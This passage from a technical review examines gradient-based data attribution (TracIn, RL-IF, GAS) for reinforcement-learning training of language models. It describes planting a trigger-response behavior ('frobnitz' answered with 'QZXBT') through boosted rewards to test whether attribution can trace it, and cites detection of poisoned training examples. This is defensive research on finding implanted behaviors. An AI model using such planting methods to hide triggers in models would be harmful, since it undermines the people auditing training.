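| Llama 3.2-1B | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |

SGD-influence also models later updates through products of second-derivative matrices, so these figures don't measure TracIn. They do show how much the assumed optimizer matters when the rest of the method is similar. The advantage reversed when Deng and colleagues trained a small digit classifier with SGD. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, SGD-influence reached 0.968 and AdamW-influence 0.746. The lower figures for Llama may be partly due to the compression, which kept ten subsets of 256 parameters from a model with about a billion.

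The error grew much faster with training length at high learning rates. With four times as many training tokens, AdamW-influence on GPT-2 fell from 0.734 to 0.327 at the highest learning rate, but only from 0.842 to 0.785 at the lowest. On the digit classifiers, AdamW-influence ranked the examples within a step almost perfectly when very few steps remained. The optimizer mismatch also accounted for a larger share of SGD-influence's error at low learning rates and near the end of training. These results suggest that ignoring Adam causes more error than the linear approximation does in scores for a single round at the small learning rates common in reinforcement learning.

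TracIn itself appears only in Deng and colleagues' data-selection experiments, where they chose 50% or 80% of the examples for fine-tuning Llama. It gave the worst result of four methods in all eight comparisons. The other methods also differed from TracIn in how they treated later updates or when they chose the data, so TracIn's worse results can't be attributed to Adam alone.

All these tests used supervised training, and Deng and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. Hu and colleagues studied reinforcement learning and used SGD for five of their six control tasks, so the simple formula matches the optimizer in those five. They used Adam for the sixth task and their language model but kept the SGD formula as an approximation, which they list as a limitation.

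## What the score leaves out: later updates and later sampling

A rollout's score covers only the updates that used the rollout. By the end of training, the change those updates made may have grown, faded or changed direction.

An update can affect later training in two ways. Later updates start from shifted parameters, so even the same later rollouts have different gradients and move the policy by different amounts. This is the *optimization effect*. The shifted policy also samples different rollouts in later rounds and learns from those, which is the *sampling effect*. Suppose one rewarded rollout makes a model slightly more likely to mention goblins. The next buffer will contain a few more goblin responses, and if the reward favors them, training will make goblins even more common. But each of those responses may also have a smaller gradient than before, because the model already assigns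 it a higher probability.

Supervised learning on a fixed dataset has only the optimization effect. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) distinguishes two experiments that give the same result on a fixed dataset but not in reinforcement learning. Both cancel the update from one training example. *Replay* then repeats the rest of training on the recorded data, so it includes only the optimization effect. *Recollection* lets the altered policy collect its own data from that point on, so it also includes the effect on later sampling.

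### How RL-IF follows a change through training

Liu and colleagues use the name RL-LOO for the effect of removing one occurrence of a sample, which is a recollection effect. Their estimator, RL-IF, approximates it without rerunning training by tracking $\Delta$, the difference between the parameters with and without the occurrence.

Suppose the removed occurrence is $z^*$. The original update moved the parameters by $-\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta,z^*)$ on its account, so removing it shifts them by the opposite amount:

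$$\Delta=\frac{\eta}{b}\nabla\ell(\theta,z^*).$$

Every later update changes this difference. In a later round, let $\Delta_0$ be the difference when the policy samples its buffer and $\Delta_j$ the difference after the round's $j$-th update. To first order,

$$\Delta_j=M_j\,\Delta_{j-1}+Q_j\,\Delta_0.$$

(Liu and colleagues write $A$ and $B$ for these matrices, but $A$ already stands for the advantage here.)

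The first term is the optimization effect. Its matrix, $M_j=I-\eta H_j$, also appears in Wang, Song and colleagues' formula for fixed data. Here $H_j$ is the curvature of the loss (its matrix of second derivatives), averaged over the minibatch. If the curvature in some direction is 2 and the learning rate $\eta$ is 0.1, each update multiplies the difference in that direction by 0.8, leaving 11% of it after ten updates. If the curvature is $-2$, the factor is 1.2, and the difference grows sixfold over ten updates.

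The second term is the sampling effect:

$$Q_j=-\frac{\eta}{b}\sum_{x\in B_j}\nabla\ell(\theta_{j-1},x)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\theta_0}(x)^{\top}.$$

Multiplying the last factor by $\Delta_0$ gives the proportional change in the probability of sampling $x$. If this is 0.02, the altered policy would sample $x$ about 2% more often, so the formula adds 2% of $x$'s contribution to the original update. The formula thus uses the recorded rollouts in place of the ones that the altered policy would have sampled. $Q_j$ is zero for the rest of the round that contains the removed occurrence, because the policy has already filled that round's buffer.

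At the end of training, the estimate is $\nabla f(\theta_T)\cdot\Delta_T$. Setting $M_j$ to the identity and $Q_j$ to zero leaves the original difference unchanged by every later update. With the loss $-A_i\log\pi_\theta$, the estimate is then

$$-\frac{\eta}{b}\,A_i\;g_i(\theta)\cdot\nabla f(\theta_T).$$

This is a TracIn term, except that the sign is reversed because RL-LOO measures the effect of removing the rollout, and the target's gradient comes from the end of training instead of the time of the update. Setting only $Q_j$ to zero gives an optimization-only version, RL-IF-opt.

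In RL-IF, Liu and colleagues start with the target's gradient at the end of training and carry it backward through the updates. One backward sweep can therefore score every rollout occurrence, without a separate calculation through the rest of training for each rollout. This still takes substantial computing time. On two simulated-robot tasks, the optimization-only calculation took 14 to 16 seconds per round, compared with 18 to 19 for ordinary sampling and training.

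### A small change that sampling makes 25 times larger

The following example is an illustration, not a published result. A policy has a single logit $\theta$ and gives answer A with probability $q=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and answer B otherwise. Answer A earns a reward of 1, answer B earns 0, and the baseline is the success rate $q$. As in the background section's two-outcome example, the expected update is $\eta\,q(1-q)$. We assume the learning rate is small enough that training closely follows these expected updates.

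The logit moves slowly while answer A is rare, since $q(1-q)$ is 0.0099 at $q=0.01$ and 0.25 at $q=0.5$. A small early increase in the logit therefore acts as a head start. The run with the increase follows the same path as the run without it, but a fixed number of updates ahead. A fixed lead in time corresponds to a larger gap when both runs are moving faster, so the gap grows in proportion to $q(1-q)$:

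| Success rate without the early increase | Gap in the logit, relative to the original increase |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 4.8 |
| 0.10 | 9.1 |
| 0.50 | 25 |
| 0.90 | 9.1 |
| 0.99 | 1 |

At a learning rate of 0.01 with one rollout per update, one extra rollout with the rewarded answer A raises the logit by about 0.01 when $q=0.01$, which increases the success rate from 0.0100 to only 0.0101. After about 10,800 updates, the success rate is 0.5 without the extra rollout and 0.562 with it, a logit difference of 0.25. The extra rollout gives the run a head start of about 100 updates, which is also the average number the policy would need to sample A by itself.

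The optimization effect does not contribute to this growth. If we hold the later rollouts and their advantages fixed, raising the logit by $\delta$ changes every rollout's plain gradient by $-q(1-q)\delta$. The advantages average to zero, so these equal changes cancel when weighted by them. In RL-IF's terms, $M$ is 1 and $Q$ is $\eta\,q(1-q)(1-2q)$. The sampling term is positive until $q$ reaches 0.5 and negative afterward, which is why the gap later shrinks.

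With the log-odds of answer A as the target, TracIn gives the early rollout a score of 0.01. In the run with this rollout, the log-odds rise by 4.845 over 10,800 updates, and TracIn attributes the other 4.835 to later rollouts. These scores correctly record which updates moved the policy. But without the early rollout, the log-odds after 10,800 updates would have been lower by 0.25, not by 0.01. A replay experiment would also give 0.01, so its agreement with TracIn would not reveal the missing 0.24.

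The size of the effect depends on the algorithm and on when one measures the target. Under GRPO with large groups, the expected update is proportional to $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so the same increase grows by a factor of 5 instead of 25. Near the end of training, both runs give answer A almost every time, so an investigator who compared only the final policies would conclude that the early rollout made no difference.

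### What a log can reveal about the sampling effect

Rege proves that the recollection effect of a small change equals the replay effect averaged over the ways the original run could have continued, plus a correction. The correction depends on how the change alters each continuation's probability and on the resulting value of the target. It is zero if the later data don't depend on the policy, or if all continuations lead to the same value.

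In general, no number of replay results can supply this correction. Rege's proof uses a family of two-round environments in which the second round produces either 0 or 1, and the final model equals that outcome. In the original run, both outcomes are equally likely in every environment. The environments differ in how strongly these probabilities respond to a change in the learner, a strength denoted by $\gamma$. Replay always gives an effect of zero because the recorded outcome alone determines the final model. The recollection effect is $\gamma/4$ per unit of change, but neither the original run's probabilities nor any replay depends on $\gamma$.

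Language-model training on a fixed set of prompts usually avoids this problem. The model affects later data only through its responses, and we can compute the probability of any recorded response under any saved or reconstructed parameters. Rege shows that in this case one can correct for sampling by weighting each possible continuation by

$$\Lambda=\prod_{\text{later rollouts}}\frac{\pi_{\theta'}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\theta}(y\mid x)},$$

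where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the parameters at each point with and without the removed update. The weighted average of the final target then gives the recollection result. RL-IF's sampling term uses the same kind of reweighting, but only to first order and one round at a time.

The sampling effect can therefore be recovered in principle, but not from one training log, because the average is over all the ways the run could have continued and an investigator has only one. The weights can also vary a lot. If the ratios for 16,000 later rollouts each differ from 1 by a random 1%, their product typically differs from 1 by a factor of three or four in either direction. The method also fails if the prompts or rewards depend on the current parameters in some unknown way, for example if users choose their prompts after unlogged conversations with the latest model.

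Leaving out the correction can reverse the sign of an effect. Rege demonstrates this with a two-round bandit, in which a learner chooses between two options in each round. The learner starts with a 0.25 probability of choosing option 1, chooses it, receives a reward, and moves to a probability of 0.5. Suppose that in the second round option 1 always gives a reward, option 2 gives one 95% of the time, and the learning rate is 1.5. By Rege's formulas, raising the probability of option 1 by 0.01 before the second choice lowers its average final probability by 0.0006 under replay but raises it by 0.0082 under recollection.

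The signs differ because the learner divides each reward by the probability of the option it chose. With the second choice fixed, a higher probability of option 1 makes the upward step after choosing option 1 smaller and the downward step after choosing option 2 larger. At this learning rate, these changes more than cancel the extra 0.01. Under recollection, the extra probability makes the learner more likely to choose option 1 again, and a reward for either option brings that option's probability to about 95%. The second choice therefore affects the final probabilities far more than the size of the step does.

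A learning rate this large is unrealistic for a language model. Rege also proves that in such bandits the gap between replay and recollection shrinks with the square of the learning rate, as long as the probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. But the upper bound on the gap grows with the square of the number of remaining rounds and with the inverse cube of the smallest probability allowed. For a probability target, a learning rate of 0.01, a smallest probability of 0.01 and 100 remaining rounds, the bound is 62,500, which is too large to be useful. So the theorem helps least when tracing a behavior that started out rare.

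### Does the sampling effect matter in practice?

Hu and colleagues restrict their scores to a single round partly because of the sampling effect. They warn that scores ignoring it would deviate significantly from the intended quantity, and that the errors "may compound exponentially over rounds". But Liu and colleagues find that including the sampling effect barely changes the accuracy of their estimates on two robot tasks, Ant and HalfCheetah.

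They tested this by removing 100 random subsets of 4,096 samples from two-round training runs. For each subset, they retrained the policy 32 times with newly sampled later rollouts and averaged the change in validation loss. They then added up the attribution scores in each subset and calculated the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between these sums and the average changes in loss.

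| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.031 | −0.063 |
| TracIn | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.191 | 0.218 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.192 | 0.218 |

These results suggest that following later updates improves on TracIn, although the standard error of TracIn's Ant result, 0.102, leaves the size of the improvement uncertain. They are much weaker evidence that sampling is unimportant. In a two-round run, removing a record from the first round can change later sampling only once, and removing one from the second round can't change it at all, so changes in sampling can't compound. In the two-answer example, one later update at a success rate of 0.01 would enlarge the original increase by only about 0.01%, so a two-round test would find no sampling effect there either.

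All the correlations are also low. Noise in the retraining may explain much of this, but a sampling effect that neither version of RL-IF captures could also contribute. In practice, Liu and colleagues calculate the sampling term from the probability of each action in its recorded state. This ignores that an altered policy would reach different states, which could matter a great deal for a walking robot. It would matter less for a language model that answers fixed prompts, because the probability of a complete response already covers all its tokens.

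The training setup may also have kept the sampling effect small. Liu and colleagues used the KL-penalized form of PPO. Besides limiting policy changes within a round, the penalty adds curvature to the loss, which strengthens the optimization effect. Their standard settings for Ant and HalfCheetah have KL coefficients of 5 and 1 and a learning rate of 0.0001. (They also use Adam, although the recursion assumes SGD.)

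The sampling effect did matter on FrozenLake, a small grid-navigation task, under the standard settings of no KL penalty and a learning rate of 0.005. Liu and colleagues compared the scores with the effects of removing individual samples, which they estimated from 256 retraining runs over two rounds. The correlation with these effects was 0.687 for the full version of RL-IF, 0.461 for the optimization-only version and 0.538 for TracIn. The last two figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the ranking isn't secure, but the result shows that the near-tie on Ant and HalfCheetah may not hold elsewhere.

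To look for the reason, Liu and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss in each task, which was 1.3 on FrozenLake, 65 on HalfCheetah and 2,400 on Ant. They combined these figures with the learning rate and the sensitivity of the rollout probabilities to get a rough indicator of how much sampling should matter. The indicator was about 18,000 times higher for FrozenLake than for Ant. Three tasks are too few to establish a rule, but one could measure the same quantities in a language-model run before deciding to ignore sampling.

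Their theoretical argument for a small sampling effect depends on a shrinking learning rate. In round $t$, let $\rho_t$ be an upper limit on the sampling effect relative to the optimization effect. Over all the later rounds, the relative gap between the full and optimization-only calculations is at most

$$\prod_t(1+\rho_t)-1.$$

If $\rho_t$ stays at 0.05 for 100 rounds, this is about 130. Liu and colleagues assume that the learning rate falls in inverse proportion to the number of rounds since the removed sample, so $\rho_t$ falls from 0.05 to 0.025, then 0.017, and so on. Their bound for 100 rounds is then only 0.32. This theorem is compatible with Hu and colleagues' warning because the same formula allows exponential growth when the learning rate is constant. An upper bound doesn't show that such growth occurs, but the two-answer example shows that substantial growth is possible.

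It is still unclear how much later updates and later sampling matter in long language-model runs. These runs usually use very small learning rates, which limits both effects in any one update. But they may last for thousands of updates, and some popular algorithms use no KL penalty. Liu and colleagues write that a small sampling effect "need not hold universally".

### Effects that change over time

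The optimization effect alone is enough to make TracIn's scores differ from a rollout's long-term effect. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues held all later rollouts fixed and measured the effects of removing samples over one to five rounds. TracIn agreed closely with the measured effects over one round but not over longer periods, while the correlation for RL-IF declined only slowly. This is good evidence for using TracIn within a round and against treating its scores as long-term forecasts.

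In LunarLander, where an agent learns to land a spacecraft, an effect could also change direction. Liu and colleagues measured the effect of removing two samples that helped stabilize the lander. The samples appeared harmful over a short period but proved beneficial over a longer one. These are two chosen examples, so they don't show how often such reversals happen. Liu and colleagues also found a more systematic bias, in which short-term attribution tended to overestimate the long-term value of samples from late in an episode.

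If the original update lowered the target, its negative score is correct even if later updates raise the target. The later increase counts toward the rollouts used in those later updates. An investigator could easily mistake this kind of reversal for an error in TracIn.

*Replay leave-one-out* is a compromise between TracIn and a full rerun. *Non-Local Data Attribution for On-policy Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 workshop paper from the same research group, defines it as the effect of removing a sample while keeping the later rollout buffers fixed. Because the data is fixed, established methods from supervised learning can trace that effect through later updates, and the paper reports a strong correlation with retraining. The target comes from the rollouts of a later, better-performing policy, so the scores can reflect what a sample contributed to success several rounds afterward.

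That result supports the estimates of the optimization effect. It can't show whether the sampling effect is small, because the definition excludes it.

Rege describes a way to include part of the sampling effect. The altered policy influences the data for a chosen number of rounds. After that, the data follow the original run's probabilities while the altered parameters continue to train. Choosing zero rounds gives the average replay effect, and choosing all the remaining rounds gives full recollection. The error equals the sum of the sampling contributions from the rounds left out. Using only a few rounds is therefore reasonable if those contributions shrink quickly, but it would miss most of the growth in the two-answer example, which takes thousands of updates.

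### The question TracIn answers

Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their single-round scores have no clear counterfactual interpretation. *BXRL* (2026), a paper on explaining the behavior of reinforcement learning agents, concludes that the scores show only whether a record's gradient pointed in a helpful or harmful direction.

This seems a little too pessimistic for TracIn with the correct step sizes and weights. Its scores approximately add up to the actual change in a fixed target, so their sizes matter as well as their signs. For a single update, a rollout's score also approximates the immediate effect of leaving out that rollout's term.

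So TracIn can measure how much the updates from a rollout changed the target when they were made. It can do this without accounting for later sampling because it takes the rollouts that the policy sampled as given. For a goblin habit, the highest scores might well belong to rollouts from the middle of training, when the behavior was already common enough to spread quickly. Updates from those rollouts produced most of the direct increase in the habit, but an earlier rollout with a tiny score may have determined when the habit began to spread.

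## A test with a planted behavior

Testing whether attribution scores identify the right rollouts requires a training run where the source of the behavior is already known. Nautiyal made such runs by planting a behavior in a small language model, and released the setup as BehaviorTrace, a set of tests for attribution methods in reinforcement learning.

### How the behavior was planted

The planted behavior was to answer prompts containing the made-up word "frobnitz" with another made-up word, "QZXBT". The model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, first had 200 steps of supervised training on ten examples of this pairing, then 1,000 steps of GRPO without a KL penalty. Each GRPO step used four prompts with four responses each, for 16,000 rollouts in total.

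During the first 200 steps, the training code selected half of the rollouts at random and added 8 to the reward of any selected rollout that contained QZXBT. An attribution method should find these boosted rollouts. Nautiyal repeated the procedure with three random seeds and tested each final model on 20 new prompts that contained "frobnitz" but didn't ask for QZXBT. The models used QZXBT on 100%, 40% and 70% of these prompts.

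In the retraining check from the background section, removing the boosted rollouts lowered the behavior's frequency by 0.35, 0.15 and 0.30 on the three seeds, while removing random ones had no effect. With 20 test prompts, a fall of 0.15 is only three prompts, but the contrast with random removal is consistent. Nautiyal ran this check on earlier, closely matched runs in which the bonus applied throughout training. Those runs predate integrity checks that later caught one run resuming from an old checkpoint. On seed 0, the retrained model still used the word on about 65% of the prompts because the supervised warm-up had already taught the pairing, which the boosted rollouts then strengthened.

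The random selection makes the boosted rollouts harder to identify. On seed 0, about 47% of the rollouts from the first 200 steps received the bonus. Only half were eligible, so roughly 94% must have contained QZXBT. Whether a rollout got the bonus therefore depended mostly on chance rather than its text.

Suppose three of the four responses in a group contain QZXBT, two of those three get the bonus, and all other rewards are equal. The advantages are then 1 for the two boosted responses and $-1$ for the others. The unboosted response with the word has a negative advantage, so its update makes QZXBT less likely. The response without the word may have a positive score, because making it less likely can make QZXBT more likely. If all four responses get the bonus, every advantage is zero. At a 47% boost rate, about one boosted rollout in ten would be in such a group. So even an exact calculation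 of each rollout's contribution wouldn't reproduce the list of boosted rollouts perfectly.

### Ranking with one gradient per step

In the main experiment, Nautiyal saved a compressed gradient for each training step and assigned it to all 16 rollouts in that step. Each method then ranked all 16,000 rollouts. In a run with 1,500 boosted rollouts, for example, precision was the share of the top 1,500 that were boosted, with fractional credit when a tie straddled the cutoff.

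The table gives precision for the whole run, then precision when the ranking covers only the early steps with nonzero gradients, which Nautiyal calls the trained window.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracInCP | 0.402 / 0.472 | 0.392 / 0.452 | 0.413 / 0.452 |
| Norm-only control | 0.422 / 0.466 | 0.396 / 0.465 | 0.385 / 0.450 |
| Chance | 0.094 / 0.472 | 0.094 / 0.468 | 0.086 / 0.432 |

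Over the whole run, TracInCP did more than four times as well as chance. But the norm-only control, which ranks steps by the length of their gradients and doesn't use a target, beat it on two of the three seeds, so the comparison with chance alone is not good evidence that TracInCP traced the behavior.

Gradient length is informative because GRPO's normalization gives every group with varied rewards advantages of similar size, while groups with equal rewards contribute nothing. A step's gradient length therefore depends heavily on how many of its four groups had varied rewards. The randomly assigned bonus made rewards vary within groups, so the long gradients tended to come from steps in which the bonus was active.

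Inside the trained window, every method scored within about 0.03 of chance, so TracInCP did not identify which responses earned the reward for QZXBT. Its success over the whole run came almost entirely from telling early steps from late ones. On seed 0, its precision of 0.402 implies that about 85% of its top-ranked rollouts came from the first 200 steps, when that reward was active, compared with 20% for a random ranking.

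All 16 rollouts in a step share one saved gradient, so no method could have identified the individual boosted rollouts from these data. The best possible ranking would put the steps with the most boosted rollouts first, and its precision would have been only 0.582, 0.572 and 0.551 on the three seeds, about 0.11 above chance within the trained window.

The failure within the window is therefore evidence against using TracIn with one gradient per step, but not against the rollout score. The norm-only result is a more general warning that high precision isn't evidence that a TracIn score has identified the behavior's direction if gradient length alone, without a target, is equally precise. Length still belongs in the score, because a longer gradient moves the parameters further.

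Nautiyal also included a baseline modeled on the local approach of Hu and colleagues, which explains a checkpoint using only its most recent rollouts. The baseline had a precision of zero because the bonus had stopped long before the final rounds. This is expected for a method that uses only recent training, and it is weak evidence about how well such a method explains a single update.

### Renormalized TracIn

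Dividing each gradient by its length keeps length from dominating a ranking. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) proposed this in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* for finding malicious examples in a training set. They call the resulting version of TracInCP gradient aggregated similarity, or GAS.

The motivating experiment used 10,000 photographs of frogs and airplanes, plus 150 handwritten zeros labeled "airplane". Networks trained on this mixture always classified new zeros as airplanes, while networks trained only on the photographs classified handwritten digits almost at random. The 150 zeros clearly caused the airplane predictions, but neither TracInCP nor any other existing estimator tested consistently ranked them among the five most influential examples.

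The reason was that the networks learned the zeros too easily. Each zero helped the network predict the others, and the typical loss on the zeros was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs. Examples with low loss tend to have short gradients, so the zeros' dot products were small. When Hammoudeh and Lowd rescaled every gradient to length 1, the five highest-ranked examples were consistently zeros.

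For a rollout $i$ and a target $f$, with the advantage as the only weight, the normalized score is

$$\text{GAS}_i(f)=\text{sign}(A_i)\sum_{t}\frac{\eta_t}{b}\,\frac{g_i(\theta_t)\cdot\nabla f(\theta_t)}{\|g_i(\theta_t)\|\,\|\nabla f(\theta_t)\|},$$

where the sum runs over the chosen checkpoints. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It ranges from $-1$ for opposite directions to 1 for identical ones.

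Normalization removes the length of the gradient and the size of the advantage, keeping only the advantage's sign. Suppose one rollout has an advantage of 2, a gradient of length 3 and a cosine of 0.2 with a target gradient of length 1. Another has an advantage of 0.5, a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.6. Their contributions to the target, before multiplication by the learning rate, are 1.2 and 0.3. GAS ranks the second rollout higher, although the first moved the target four times as far. GAS may therefore be better at finding a group of related examples, but its scores don't add up to the change in the target.

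In Nautiyal's step-level test, GAS had precisions of 0.404, 0.383 and 0.421, matching an ordinary dot product to three decimal places on every seed. This is a little surprising if gradient length explains the results, since GAS ignores length. The scores probably match because both methods mainly separate steps that had a gradient from steps that had none, which score zero either way, and normalization can't fix a ranking that is limited by the shared gradients.

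### Separate gradients and the fluency confound

Nautiyal next computed a separate gradient for each of the responses freshly sampled from the checkpoint at step 100. The task was to rank a response containing QZXBT above another response to the same prompt that lacked it. The measure, AUC, is the share of such pairs that a method orders correctly, so random guessing gives 0.5.

At this checkpoint, 82% to 93% of the responses contained QZXBT, so a response without the word was unusual for the policy and tended to have a lower probability. One can therefore often recognize the behavior from the response's probability alone. Nautiyal calls the average log-probability of a response's tokens its *fluency*.

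On seed 2, fluency alone had an AUC of 0.724 over 882 pairs, compared with 0.721 for gradient length and 0.669 for GAS with each group's average gradient subtracted. On all three seeds, fluency did at least as well as every gradient method computed on the same responses. Fluency did worst on seed 2, where the smallest share of responses contained QZXBT. This fits the explanation, because a response without the word was less unusual there.

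To control for fluency, Nautiyal fitted a straight line predicting each score from fluency within a group, then ranked the responses by their residuals. The target for GAS was the contrast between two written sentences that differ only in whether they contain QZXBT. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-only control | 0.726 (0.655 to 0.787) | 0.524 (0.428 to 0.615) | 0.737 (0.684 to 0.789) |
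| GAS with group centering | 0.486 (0.415 to 0.570) | 0.624 (0.548 to 0.700) | 0.629 (0.573 to 0.688) |

Gradient direction separated the responses on seeds 1 and 2 but not on seed 0, while gradient length separated them on seeds 0 and 2 but not on seed 1. Before the final test, Nautiyal required direction to clearly beat both chance and gradient length, with a confidence interval no wider than 0.15. No seed met this requirement; seed 1 came closest, with an interval 0.152 wide.

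GAS then had an AUC of 0.526 on a second set of responses from the same seed 1 checkpoint, with an interval that included 0.5. This changed the verdict from "separates" to "does not separate". Nautiyal concludes that a single run isn't enough to tell whether the direction carries a signal.

That conclusion is sound, but the two results differ less than the reversal suggests. The first interval implies a standard error of about 0.04. If the second result was about as precise, the two differ by roughly 1.8 standard errors, which is unusual but not extraordinary. A weak signal near 0.57 could produce both results. The difference between seeds may also be partly real, since Hammoudeh and Lowd note in their survey that changing the random seed can significantly change an example's influence. More draws from each checkpoint would help separate these explanations.

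This experiment is only an indirect test of TracIn. The new responses never contributed to an update. They were labeled by whether they contained QZXBT, not by whether they had received the bonus, and about half of the responses with the word received no bonus. GAS also discards the sizes of the advantages and gradients. Nautiyal tested TracInCP itself only with one gradient per step. Liu and colleagues' comparison of TracIn with retraining is more direct evidence about the score, although it used simulated robots.

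Still, the result casts doubt on the hope that reading the highest-ranked rollouts will reveal what the model learned. TracIn depends on the direction of a rollout's gradient to distinguish one behavior from another. If that direction barely separates responses with the behavior from those without it, the ranking will depend mostly on advantage and gradient length. The scores could still be correct as shares of the change in the target.

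### Where the signal survived

The clearest positive result came from the gradient of the QZXBT tokens alone. Nautiyal compared this gradient with the two targets that don't use a contrast. The *in-context* target is taken from QZXBT in real responses, and the *constructed* target is taken from QZXBT placed at the start of a reply.

| Seed | Cosine with in-context target | Cosine with constructed target |
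|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.230 | −0.027 |
| 1 | 0.114 | 0.002 |
| 2 | 0.295 | −0.111 |

All three in-context cosines are far above the expected error of about 0.004 from compressing the gradients with CountSketch. The constructed target had almost no alignment on two seeds and pointed the wrong way on the third. An investigator who used it on seed 2 could have concluded that rewarding QZXBT made the model less likely to output it.

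The in-context result doesn't quite demonstrate attribution. Both gradients come from the same word in similar contexts, so they should align somewhat anyway, and the comparison doesn't identify which responses received the bonus. The model also uses the same parameters to read and produce a token, which could strengthen the alignment for a single rare word. But the shared parameters can't fully explain the result, because the constructed target involves the same word and didn't align.

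The importance of context is consistent with a supervised experiment. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true-or-false, multiple choice and JSON, and measured the cosines between the examples' gradients, corrected for noise. The cosine was near 0.4 between different benchmarks in the same type of format, but near zero for the same benchmark in different types of format.

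Kim and colleagues left the model's vocabulary parameters out of these gradients, so shared answer words can't directly explain the result. A target written in the wrong format could similarly favor rollouts with that format over rollouts with the behavior. The experiment covered short question answering and didn't test which examples changed the model, but it suggests that the constructed target's failure isn't unique to QZXBT.

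Another supervised experiment supports scoring tokens separately. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts, so only the documents that stated a fact could have taught the model that fact. In one test, 50 documents stated each of 50 facts, and other documents imitated the wording of the test questions. Ranking whole documents by gradient dot product recovered only 1% of the correct documents.

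Two changes together raised this to 100%. Yu and colleagues scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, which kept irrelevant tokens from diluting the score. They also replaced each token's log-probability with its log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$. This divides the token's gradient by $1-p$, so a token with a probability of 0.99 counts a hundred times as much as before. Either change alone recovered about a third of the correct documents. With both changes, a layer-by-layer version of TracIn also had nearly perfect recall on this type of fact.

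The improvement was smaller for invented rules that assigned objects to queues by a single attribute. In a separate retraining test on real facts, keeping only the top ten tokens made little difference once log-odds were used. Token selection seems most useful when the behavior is concentrated in a few words, as with QZXBT. Its value for habits like flattery is still unknown.

For policy-gradient training, both changes have the same drawback as GAS. If the policy already gives QZXBT a probability of 0.99, rewarding the word produces only a small gradient. Log-odds make the word easier to find but overstate how far that update moved the policy. One could use log-odds to find the relevant words, then use the original weights to calculate how much each rollout contributed.

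### Controls for future tests

Nautiyal turns these problems into a checklist for evaluating attribution in reinforcement learning:

- **Gradient length.** Compare the method with a norm-only ranking that has no target.
- **Room for improvement.** Calculate chance and the best possible result for the saved data before choosing a standard for success.
- **Parameter coverage.** Confirm that the compressed gradients include the parameters and tokens involved in the behavior. An earlier version of BehaviorTrace failed this check.
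- **Target context.** Build the target from places where the behavior actually occurs, not from an artificial continuation.
- **Fluency.** Compare the method with a ranking by average token log-probability, then remove fluency's effect or match responses that have similar fluency.
- **Repetition.** Use several training seeds and several sets of responses from each checkpoint.

These controls take little compute compared with training, except for the additional seeds. The fluency correction is linear, so it can't remove a curved relationship. Comparing responses of similar fluency avoids the assumption of linearity, but only seed 2 had more than 100 matched pairs.

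A test with a planted word also can't show whether attribution is better than simpler searches. Nautiyal notes that searching for QZXBT and checking the advantage nearly reproduces the list of boosted rollouts. Keyword search was also a strong competitor in Yu and colleagues' experiment. Attribution would be more useful for a behavior whose causes don't resemble it, but then it is much harder to know which rollouts the method should find.

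All BehaviorTrace results come from one author, one 1.5-billion-parameter model and one planted token. The explanation for the norm-only result depends on GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so gradient norm may be less informative under PPO. No replication or published reply had appeared by early December 2026. The most useful addition would be to save the original rollouts with their advantages and compare their summed TracIn scores with the measured change in the probability of QZXBT after each update. This would test the score directly, even in groups where the bonus canceled out or a response containing the token had a negative advantage.

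## What filtering and inspecting rollouts show

In most tests of gradient scores in reinforcement learning, researchers use the scores to choose which rollouts to train on and then measure whether training improves, rather than planting a behavior to trace. Several groups report large gains. But filtering can work well even when the scores are too inaccurate to trace a particular behavior to its source.

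### Removing low-scoring records within a round

In the simplest version of this experiment, Hu and colleagues scored every record in one round's buffer for its effect on return, removed those with negative scores, and retrained from the policy that started the round. In four control tasks, this mostly raised the test return, while removing a similar number of records at random mostly lowered it. This is good evidence that the negative-scoring records, taken together, limited the policy's improvement in that round.

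The paper's training algorithm, iterative influence-based filtering (IIF), repeats the removal in every round and uses the improved policy to collect the next buffer. Across six control tasks, IIF needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds than standard PPO to reach the same performance. Random filtering did worse than no filtering.

On LunarLander, removing the lowest-scoring eighth of the negative records saved an average of 28% of the rounds, but removing all the negative records saved only 9%. Removing them all would be best if every negative score identified a harmful record and the effects of records added up. Hu and colleagues think it saved less because the effects don't add up. They chose the fraction to remove for each task separately and reported the best setting, which somewhat favors IIF.

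They then used IIF to make a 2.7-billion-parameter language model less toxic. IIF converged to a higher reward than standard PPO in about a quarter of the running time. It discarded about half the rollouts, which cut the time per round from 88 to 45 seconds. Any filter that discarded as many would have saved about as much time per round, regardless of the quality of its scores. IIF also needed only 49% as many rounds, and that saving depends on which rollouts it removed.

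### Agreement with the rest of the buffer

In the control tasks, IIF takes its target from the same buffer that it filters and computes every score at the start of the round. The target's gradient is then the average of the buffer's own advantage-weighted gradients. Considering only the policy part of the loss, the score of record $i$ in a buffer of $n$ records is

$$A_i\,g_i\cdot\frac1n\sum_jA_j\,g_j=\frac1n\Big[A_i^2\,\|g_i\|^2+\sum_{j\neq i}A_iA_j\;g_i\cdot g_j\Big].$$

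The first term in the brackets is the record's agreement with itself, which is never negative. The second is its agreement with all the other records. The score is negative only when the second term is negative and larger in magnitude than the first, so IIF removes records that conflict with the other records taken together.

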